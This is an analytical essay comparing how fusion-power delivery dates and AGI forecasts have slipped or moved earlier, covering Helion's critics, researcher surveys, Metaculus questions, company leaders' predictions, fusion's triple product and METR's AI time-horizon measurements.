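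Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics challenged an assumption in a 2023 paper Kirtley co-wrote. Helion wants the nuclei in its plasma to stay much hotter than the electrons, because nuclei do the fusing and hot electrons radiate energy away. But collisions between nuclei and electrons tend to even out their temperatures. Lackner's group calculated that this makes the conditions for energy gain much more demanding than Helion's analysis suggested.

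Slough, who helped start Helion and has since split with it, thinks that firing the plasmas together so fast causes violent instabilities, which destroy the magnetic structure holding each ring together before enough fusion can happen. He also considers Helion's long-term fuel, deuterium and helium-3, physically implausible in this design. The fuel must reach about 200 million degrees, and helium-3 is extremely scarce, so Helion would have to make its own.

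Helion gives Lackner and Slough much the same answer, that its pulses are very short. The nuclei need to stay hotter than the electrons only until the machine has recovered the energy, and Kirtley says many instabilities don't have time to grow. He calls Slough's models dated. Helion replies to Nicolas that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates assume.

These are reasonable replies, and outsiders could settle the matter if they had measurements of how fast the electrons heat up, how long the merged plasma lasts and how much electricity returns to the capacitors after each pulse. Helion publishes very little of this data, which Carter said made it hard to assess the company's progress. Its refusal to publish more is a reason, for now, to give the critics' calculations more weight than Helion's schedule.

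### Dates at other companies

Other companies have missed dates too, though their targets differ so much that comparing their slip rates would mean little.

| Company | Early promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | In 2014, a prototype of a compact reactor within five years | No working prototype |
| TAE Technologies | In 2019, commercialisation in about five years | In 2025, a pilot plant in the early 2030s |
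| General Fusion | In 2021, a demonstration machine running at Culham in 2025 | In 2025, a first power plant by the early to mid-2030s |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | In 2021, scientific gain above 1 from its SPARC tokamak in 2025 | In 2025, the same result in 2027 |

The 2025 dates come from *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey* (Jones, 2025). General Fusion never built the Culham machine and is running one in Canada instead. Lockheed Martin, an aerospace company with large revenues from other work, could let its fusion project fade without risking the company. A start-up with no other product has more reason to announce a new date.

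Commonwealth has the best record of the four. SPARC has slipped by two years, but the company's first power plant, ARC, is still due in the early 2030s, in line with the founders' 2018 talk of putting fusion power on the grid within 15 years. Commonwealth meant to use SPARC to learn how to build ARC, so each year that SPARC slips while ARC's date stays fixed leaves less time to use the results. Helion has compressed its schedule further by building Orion before Polaris has demonstrated net electricity. Overlapping the projects avoids the long waits in the 1976 American plan, but it risks building a power plant around a design that tests of the prototype then show to be wrong.

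### The hype cycle

Commentators often fit stories like these to the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In this model, expectations for a new technology rise far above what it can do, then collapse when early products disappoint. Expectations recover gradually as people find practical uses for the technology, which eventually becomes ordinary.

The evidence for this pattern is weak. Gartner's analysts decide where each technology sits on the curve, so their charts aren't an independent test of it. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts for 2000 to 2016 and found that very few technologies had passed through the stages in order. Many appeared for only a single year. The model is also easy to apply in hindsight, because nearly every technology has had some excitement and some disappointment.

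Private fusion funding has roughly followed the hype cycle, falling by about 70% between the 2022 and 2024 surveys and then rising fivefold by 2026. But in the hype cycle, useful products drive the recovery, and no fusion company has sold any electricity. Holland mentioned in a 2024 talk that the market for raising large sums was difficult, which could explain the fall as well as disappointment with fusion could. The hype cycle also gives no timescale, so knowing in 1958 that fusion was overhyped would not have helped anyone judge whether to expect it in 1980 or 2050.

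### What investors reward

Neuhauser writes that Helion's bold claims helped it raise $1.5 billion. The company still attracted new investment after missing its 2024 date. Those investors weren't necessarily fooled, because a company that will probably fail can still be worth investing in. A valuation of $15.5 billion would make sense, for example, if Helion had a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $155 billion. Such a valuation therefore doesn't show that investors expect fusion to arrive on Helion's schedule.

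The company with the earliest date doesn't always raise the most money. Commonwealth had raised more than $2 billion by 2023 and added $863 million in August 2025, although its target date for a power plant is several years later than Helion's. It also publishes much more of its research than Helion does. An early date may help a company attract attention and money, but two companies are too few to show how much it helps.

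Early dates mislead the public even if investors discount them. Even if all 56 companies made honest estimates that were right on average, the earliest date would probably be too early, because it would come from the company that erred most toward optimism. That date is also the most newsworthy. In 2025 only three of 45 companies expected any plant to supply a grid by 2030, but Helion's 2028 date drew much of the coverage.

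A date in a customer contract can be harder to abandon than one on a company's website. Helion needs Microsoft's consent to change their agreement, and it faces penalties if it doesn't deliver. Five companies now have power purchase agreements or something similar, according to the Nuclear Industry Association. These agreements show that customers want the electricity, which was never much in doubt. Holland takes them as a sign that commercial fusion is on the horizon, but a buyer that pays only for power it receives risks little by signing, so Microsoft's signature is weak evidence that Orion will work. The penalties would be better evidence of Helion's confidence if their size were public.

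Stock listings could do more to expose missed dates. General Fusion has joined the Nasdaq with $150 million in new funding, becoming the first fusion company to list. World Nuclear News reports that TAE has listed too, although the association's announcement described both companies as still preparing to list. Companies on an American exchange must publish regular accounts and disclose important setbacks, and investors who doubt their schedules can bet against the shares. Helion's critics can't do that because it isn't listed. Listing doesn't make forecasts accurate, because managers who want a high share price have another reason to sound optimistic, and American law protects many forecasts that carry adequate warnings. General Fusion expects to complete its current programme in 2028, the year in which Helion has promised to have a plant operating for Microsoft.

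## Whether AGI dates have receded in the same way

People have been predicting human-level AI for about as long as fusion power. The best-known collection of AI predictions seemed to show the same pattern as fusion, with human-level AI always about twenty years away. Recent forecasts don't follow that pattern, and they differ so much between groups of forecasters that the slip rate has to be calculated separately for each group.

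### Ninety-five predictions from 1950 to 2012

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the saying that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, much as Takeda and colleagues later did for fusion. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year by which a forecaster thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

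Thirty-four of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of horizons. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and were probably repeating old mistakes. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The theory failed because only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

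The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so an AI researcher who gave a technical argument could count as a non-expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and said Grace had found the error because the data were public.

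Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field, this time counting horizons of 10 to 25 years:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but it seems to be mainly futurists and people working directly on AGI who tend to predict it about twenty years away. AI Impacts (2015), the research group that published Grace's correction, cleaned up the same data and found a similar split. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Dates given in surveys also tended to be about a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, probably because people who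 expect AI soon have more reason to announce it.

*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the year a prediction was made and its horizon, the number of years until the predicted date. The horizon therefore hardly changed, which implies a slip rate near 1. But most of the predictions came from a period of about twenty years, and they were not very independent. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Some early forecasters' dates slipped faster than the average. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good gave 1978 as his date for machines that outthink people, and in 1970 he gave about 1994, a slip rate of 2.

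AI Impacts also rejected Armstrong and Sotala's argument from failed predictions. By 2012, a ten-year prediction made in 1990 could have failed, but a thirty-year one could not. Failed predictions should therefore include a larger share of short horizons than the whole collection does. If the two groups have similar horizons, newer predictions must tend to have shorter horizons than older ones did, so the old failures are weaker evidence about the new predictions than Armstrong and Sotala thought.

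A forecaster can also honestly keep placing AGI the same number of years away. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery that has a 3% chance of happening each year. Until the discovery came, the even-odds date would always be about 23 years away, and a rational forecaster would have a slip rate of 1. Armstrong and Sotala make a related distinction between problems that mostly need effort, whose timing people judge fairly well, and problems that need new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and which nobody had good grounds to expect AI to help prove in November 2026. This excuse applies less to fusion planners, because they had a list of machines to build and a year for each.

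### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of the bias in public statements because the organisers choose whom to ask. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare three surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the latest of which is the 2023 survey mentioned earlier. Each asked when machines could outperform people at every task, and when they could do so in every occupation. Both questions are about feasibility, not whether employers would adopt the machines.

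| Survey | Even odds for every task | Horizon in years | Even odds for every occupation | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The date for tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, a slip rate of about −0.2. In the 15 months between the last two surveys, during which ChatGPT came out, it moved another 13 years earlier, a rate of about −10. Over the whole seven years the rate was −2, meaning that for each year that passed, the date moved two years earlier and the remaining wait shrank by three years.

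The forecast date from the question about occupations moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, a slip rate of 4.7, which is much higher than any on Takeda and colleagues' fusion curve. Shorter-term forecasts slipped as well. Of 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Anyone applying the fusion test in the summer of 2022 could have made a reasonable case that AGI was receding.

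The wording of the question has a large effect on these dates. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the chance that machines could do every task by certain years, and the other half for the year when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys.

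The shift is still probably real, because both surveys combined the two wordings, and even the longer 2023 wait of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the new venues held similar views. The exact year is much less reliable than the direction of the shift, because the 2023 survey produced dates about 70 years apart for machines doing every task and every occupation, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

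An older survey makes the movement since 2016 look smaller. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The 2023 date of 2047 falls inside that range. The two surveys questioned different people, so this isn't a proper slip rate, but it suggests that the date experts expect may be roughly the same as it was a decade earlier, which would make the remaining wait about ten years shorter.

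*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides later evidence from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

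The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Because that date is conditional, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%, half of 80%. Interpolating between the experts' later dates puts the overall chance at 50% around 2057. Comparing that date with the researcher survey's 2047 wouldn't show how fast forecasts have slipped, because the definitions differ.

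Superforecasters' AGI dates have probably moved earlier, however. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in 2022 a group of them gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave roughly 40% by 2047, though they used a different definition of AGI. The institute also asked the same panellists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040, and the average rating rose among both experts and superforecasters.

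The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) may still be too cautious. They gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported.

### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and can revise their forecasts at any time. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has been open there since August 2020, so readers can follow forecasts for one definition over six years. Its rules require a single system that reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges can send text, images and audio as they try to expose it as a machine. The system must also pass tests of knowledge, programming and robotics.

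80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because slow progress in robotics could delay the date until long after AI had taken over office work. It also considers the definition too loose because a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

| Forecast made | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Around 2070 | | 50 |
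| December 2024 | January 2032 | 2027 to 2043 | 7.1 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 2026 to 2038 | 5.1 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | | 7.1 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | | 6.5 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 2028 to 2036 | 4.3 |

The date on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* moved about 38 years earlier between 2020 and the copy saved in December 2024, a slip rate of roughly −9. No official fusion date has ever moved like that. The forecast then behaved more like fusion's, moving three years later between February 2025 and the February 2026 copy saved by Longterm Wiki, though 80,000 Hours puts the change at two years. It then moved earlier again, from September 2032 in Longterm Wiki's March record to November 2030 on Metaculus by late July.

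The recent slip rate depends almost entirely on the starting month. It is 0.4 from February 2025 to July 2026, but −0.7 if the period starts in December 2024, so neither figure is strong evidence about the trend.

Metaculus has a second question, about "weakly general" AI, which has easier conditions and a forecast date that has slipped much more steadily. In July 2023 the median was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The date on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026 by December 2024 and September 2027 by July 2026. It had moved 20 months later in three years, a slip rate of about 0.55, but the time left until the forecast date still shrank from two and a half years to just over one.

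A forecast hasn't failed just because its median date passes without a result, since the forecasters thought there was a 50% chance that the system would come later. The question can also stay open if nobody runs the required tests on a system that might pass. But over the last three years, the AGI question whose date was closest has shown a mild version of fusion's pattern.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

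Metaculus medians can move because new people join, and following named individuals avoids this. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected repeated forecasts by well-known AI forecasters of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, chose the people it thought had the best forecasting records, and it admits that some of their definitions only loosely match this milestone.

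Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, nearly all the revisions were to later dates, and only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, followed this pattern. It described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent within about two years. In January 2026, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date for superintelligence to 2034, which, taken literally, is a slip of seven years in nine months.

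That overstates the change, because the scenario's dates were earlier than its authors' median estimates. 80,000 Hours says the forecast behind it gave only about a 25% chance that even a superhuman programmer would arrive in 2027. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives Lifland's median as about 2031. Kokotajlo and Lifland did move their dates later in 2025, but by less than the headlines implied. FutureSearch found that both had moved them earlier again by April.

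The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a larger change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

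Ege Erdil, whom Epoch AI used as its example of a researcher with multi-decade timelines, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His 14-year horizon made him one of the more cautious people in the debate, though it would have looked short compared with Metaculus forecasts in 2020.

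### Company leaders' dates for 2026 and early 2027

Leaders of AI companies have usually given the earliest dates. They see unreleased models, but they also raise money on what those models might become. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues) reported that some of these leaders expected AGI within one to four years. A few of the dates that company leaders predicted have now arrived.

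| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Missed; a similar prediction now names the end of 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could arrive "as early as 2026" | Cannot be missed, because it names only the earliest date |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Not met in full, but not yet overdue |
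| Sam Altman, October 2025 | A goal of an AI research "intern" by September 2026 | Arguably met, depending on what an intern does |

Anthropic's prediction is the most useful of these because it included a definition. In a submission to the White House, the company described systems with intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". They would also be able to use the same digital tools as a human worker and carry out long tasks on their own.

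AI has arguably reached that standard in mathematics, but there is much less evidence that it has in most other disciplines. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's prediction has a few months left, but AI would have to improve rapidly outside mathematics for it to come true.

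Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had already allowed for a later date. In January 2025 he spoke of powerful capabilities "in the next 2-3 years", which runs to early 2028, and FutureSearch shows that his forecast moved to a later date during 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "probably three to five years away" in January 2025. His new range begins in 2028, so nobody can check it yet. Altman's best-known statement, also from January 2025, gave no date. He said OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI".

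Some of these leaders' dates slip, but the forecasts are for only a year or two ahead, so the misses have been small so far. Musk's predictions have the highest slip rate of the group, at about 0.8.

### Why a closer date can still be wrong

Fusion's pattern appears most clearly in the public predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied, in which AGI researchers and futurists kept placing AGI about twenty years away. Musk's dates and those from the weaker Metaculus question also recede, but they stay one to three years away. Dates from AI researchers, superforecasters and the main Metaculus question have moved much closer since 2020, despite the setback of 2025, so it is wrong to say that these groups always put AGI twenty years away.

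That doesn't make their dates accurate. Projecting a negative slip rate forward is no safer than projecting a positive one. If the researchers' date had kept approaching at the 2022–2023 rate, the 24-year wait would have lasted only about two years, and machines would have been doing every task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2025. At the average rate since 2016, the wait would be eight years, ending in 2031. The result depends on how much of the ChatGPT shock the calculation includes.

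Large revisions also show that the earlier forecasts were poor. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but 80,000 Hours thinks it could do so by 2023 or 2024. Like fusion researchers, they misjudged their own field, though they were too cautious rather than too optimistic. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Years of revisions in one direction suggest that people were reacting too slowly to the evidence, and correcting that mistake can easily go too far.

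Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted to earlier dates. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the methods aren't as independent as they look, since the people behind them watched the same systems improve and read one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has few resolved forecasts with which to check its accuracy.

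The available checks cover short periods. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a group of forecasters whose median date for human-level AI was 2030 were about right on AI test scores for 2025 but underestimated revenue growth. Their record is a good reason to take them more seriously than someone who got 2025 wrong, but it doesn't establish that high test scores will lead to human-level AI by 2030. Fusion has also had encouraging revisions, with forecasts for a commercial plant moving much earlier during the 2010s, but nobody has built one yet.

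## Measured progress in fusion and in AI

From the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, fusion physicists doubled their main measure of progress about every 20 months, slightly faster than engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip. Even so, the forecast date for a power plant kept moving later. People who expect AGI soon often overlook this progress when they answer the fusion comparison, arguing that AI gets visibly better every few months whereas fusion only ever produced promises.

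### How the triple product tracks energy gain

Fusion researchers measure progress by the triple product of density, temperature and energy confinement time. Confinement time is how long the plasma would take to leak as much energy as it contains. A plasma can last for minutes and still have a confinement time of a fraction of a second, because heaters keep replacing the lost energy. Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of particular designs sometimes overstate their triple products by using the pulse length instead of the confinement time.

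The triple product tracks scientific gain because it compares the fuel's fusion power with its heat loss. Fusion power rises with the square of the density, since two nuclei have to meet. At the temperatures that magnetic machines aim for, it also rises with roughly the square of the temperature. The heat in the plasma is proportional to density times temperature, and the plasma loses that much heat in one confinement time. Dividing one by the other gives the triple product:

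fusion power / heat loss ∝ (density² × temperature²) / (density × temperature / confinement time)

= density × temperature × confinement time

Helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy and leave it in the plasma. Let *x* be the share of the heat loss that they replace, which rises in proportion to the triple product. External heaters must supply the remaining 1 − *x*, and the total fusion power is 5*x* times the heat loss. So, roughly:

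scientific gain ≈ 5*x* / (1 − *x*)

The gain is 1 when *x* is one-sixth. It rises to 20, about what a practical magnetic power plant would need, when *x* is 0.8. When *x* reaches 1, the plasma keeps itself hot and the operators can switch the heaters off, which physicists call ignition. Ignition takes only six times the triple product needed for a gain of 1, so modest improvements near ignition raise the gain enormously.

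Wurzel and Hsu's calculation, which includes energy lost as radiation, gives similar proportions. For deuterium-tritium fuel at its best temperature, about 160 million degrees, a gain of 1 needs a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ and ignition needs 2.9 × 10²¹. The units are nuclei per cubic metre, times thousands of electronvolts, times seconds. Those figures assume a perfectly uniform plasma. For a realistic tokamak, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) puts a gain of 1 at about 10²¹. A power plant would need 5 × 10²¹ or more, according to *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* on Fusion Energy Base, a website that Wurzel set up.

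### A 40,000-fold improvement

Wurzel and Hsu compiled published results from dozens of machines. The table shows results from some of the most important magnetic machines, along with the projected figure for ITER.

| Year | Machine | Triple product | Share of a power plant's 5 × 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, UK | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 0.00002% |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0004% |
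| 1976 | PLT, Princeton | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.06% |
| 1978 | Alcator A, MIT | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.5% |
| 1984 | Alcator C, MIT | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.4% |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 12% |
| 1995 | TFTR, Princeton | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 16% |
| 2039 | ITER (planned) | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 148% |

The triple product rose 40,000-fold in the about 26 years between T-3 and TFTR. Anyone who extended that trend in 1995 would have expected a power plant's triple product by 1999. ITER, which should exceed that level, is not due to run on deuterium and tritium until 2039.

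Expected delivery dates for fusion power slipped badly while the triple product was rising fastest. In 1968, Rose expected fusion to reach the grid between 1993 and 2003. In 1990, the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee was aiming for a demonstration plant in 2025. Measured from the middle of Rose's range, the date slipped 27 years in 22 years, or about 1.2 years per year. Over the same period, physicists increased the triple product several thousandfold.

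The pattern reversed after 1995. TFTR's triple-product record from that year still stood in Wurzel and Hsu's August 2025 update, and no tokamak came near it between 2012 and 2022. Yet on Takeda and colleagues' curve, the date for a demonstration plant stopped slipping during that decade. For most of fusion's history, a steep rise in the triple product would have been a poor guide to whether the arrival date was about to stop slipping.

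Progress plateaued mainly because the larger ignition machine that should have followed TFTR, JET and JT-60 did not exist, and researchers could improve the old machines only so far. JET later released record amounts of fusion energy in single runs, 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023. Those runs had gains of only 0.33 and 0.37, compared with JET's 0.63 in 1997, because the researchers were practising long pulses for ITER rather than trying to raise the gain.

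Private companies are even further behind on this measure. The best private result in the 2025 compilation came from Tokamak Energy's ST40, which reached 6.3 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, less than a hundredth of TFTR's record. TAE Technologies improved its type of machine 57-fold between 2017 and 2021, much faster than tokamaks improved, but it still reached less than 1/3,000 of TFTR's record. Helion's 2026 results came too late for the compilation.

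### When the records disagree

A high triple product does not guarantee a high gain. TFTR's record plasma produced a scientific gain of 0.16, about a quarter of what JET achieved two years later with a lower triple product. The TFTR plasma was roughly 500 million degrees, too hot for the simple relationship between triple product and gain to hold. Physicists can trade density for confinement time without changing the gain, but they can't use either to make up for the wrong temperature.

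Some published gains are projections. In the 1990s, researchers reported gains of 1.14 at JET and 1.2 at the upgraded JT-60, but both figures were estimates of what the machine would have achieved with deuterium-tritium fuel. When JET used that fuel in 1997, it reached a gain of 0.63. Wurzel and Hsu's chart of gain includes only fusion energy that a machine actually released.

The recent progress on that chart comes from the National Ignition Facility. Its gain was about 0.01 in 2013 and 0.03 in 2017. It rose from 0.09 to 0.69 within six months in 2021, passed 1 in December 2022, and reached 2.36 in February 2024. The best shot so far, in April 2025, had a gain of 4.13.

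The triple product did not reflect the most important part of this improvement. It was 1.6 × 10²² in both June 2017 and August 2021, although the gain had risen more than twentyfold. Laser fusion needs higher values than a tokamak, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table. The fuel had become more than twice as hot, but it blew itself apart almost twice as fast because it was burning so well. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop plotting the facility's triple product at the August 2021 shot. A measure that had been useful for decades stopped tracking progress just as the experiment began to succeed, so a flat line on a progress chart can also mislead.

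### Potter's warning about Moore's Law

In the Institute for Progress article, Brian Potter calls it misleading to compare growth in fusion's triple product with Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. Supporters of fusion often plot the two together, and the similar lines suggest that fusion has done as well as one of history's most successful technologies. Hackaday's *Can We Ever Achieve Fusion Power?* (2024) repeated Potter's warning.

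Potter objects that chips already worked when Moore's Law began, so each doubling in performance made them more useful. A machine that barely works still barely works when it gets twice as good. Technologies at fusion's stage normally improve much faster. The doubling times below are calculated from Potter's figures for the other technologies and Wurzel and Hsu's for fusion.

| Technology | Measure | Improvement | Doubling time |
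|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb, 1879–1880 | Hours before burning out | About 100 times | 2 months |
| Radio, 1894–1901 | Transmission distance | 370,000 times | 4–5 months |
| Fission reactors, 1942–1954 | Power | 20 million times | 6 months |
| Fusion, 1969–1995 | Triple product | 40,000 times | 20 months |

All three comparisons are with famous successes, so the table can't show how often a slow technology eventually works. Potter also concedes that fusion looks better if development time is counted from the discovery of the underlying science. Marconi built a radio within a few years, but physicists had already studied electricity for decades. Fusion researchers had to work out how hot plasma behaves while they were building reactors.

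The logarithmic scale of these charts adds to the confusion. Each step up the axis multiplies the triple product by ten, so by 1995 TFTR had covered 85% of the distance on the chart from T-3 to a power plant, although it had only 16% of the triple product a plant needs. Work to close the remaining gap has so far taken three decades and more than €20 billion of ITER's construction budget.

### METR's time horizon

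The closest AI equivalent to the triple-product chart comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR measures each model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes with a set probability of success, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the method, which works like this:

1. METR gives each of 228 software tasks a length, the time a professional software engineer takes to complete it.
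2. It runs an AI model on the tasks repeatedly and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has one of about 55 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). That is a 14-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every six months. The two values come from different versions of METR's task set, so the rate is approximate.

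Newer models are approaching the limits of the test. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a trend to the horizons and, following METR's rule, leaves out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The rule suggests that some models have already passed 16 hours, or two working days. If the best model had reached exactly 16 hours by October 2026, when the paper appeared, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be about five months.

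By Potter's standard, AI looks like an early technology on its way to success, with a doubling time as short as that of the first fission reactors. Seven more doublings would take it from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, in about three and a half years at one doubling every six months. The same calculation for fusion in 1995 gave the year 1999. *The Customer Is the Builder* makes similar projections for a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear, but presents them as conditional on the trend continuing. The ranges around its dates allow for variation between models but not for the possibility that METR's tasks are unrepresentative.

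### What a 50% success rate conceals

A time horizon of 16 hours means that a model has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person 16 hours, not that it can work unattended for that long. Most employers would want better odds, and requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 55 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 20 minutes at 80%.

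A simple model shows how much further the horizon might shrink. Suppose that an AI system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Then:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

For a 50% horizon of 55 minutes, this predicts an 80% horizon of about 18 minutes, close to the measured 20. The horizon at 99% reliability would be 48 seconds. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

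The assumption of a constant failure rate is crude. A model can fix its own mistakes, and METR counts the task as a success if it does. In experiments described in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, earlier errors also made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first. Qwen3, a Chinese model, stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn when it used its reasoning mode, so newer models that reason first may have less of this problem.

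The human times are uncertain too. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that for 170 of the tasks, METR used people who knew the subject but had no background on the particular task. An employee who had worked on the same software for years would probably be faster, so the horizons probably overstate how much of that employee's day a model could handle. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship bends for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. All of these are also software tasks, which computers can often check automatically and which AI companies have put great effort into.

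### Tests that run out

Most AI benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) have a maximum score, and models now reach it quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a 2025 set of research-level mathematics problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, said the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

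Researchers respond by writing harder tests. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI designed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of PhD-level questions, to challenge the strongest models. Google's Gemini 3 scored 48.4%, but experts quoted in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* said this did not mean AGI had arrived. No score on the exam could settle whether it had, because answering difficult questions is only one part of intellectual work.

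Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids the problem of maximum scores by combining many benchmarks into one open-ended index, but no score on the index marks AGI. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by three points.

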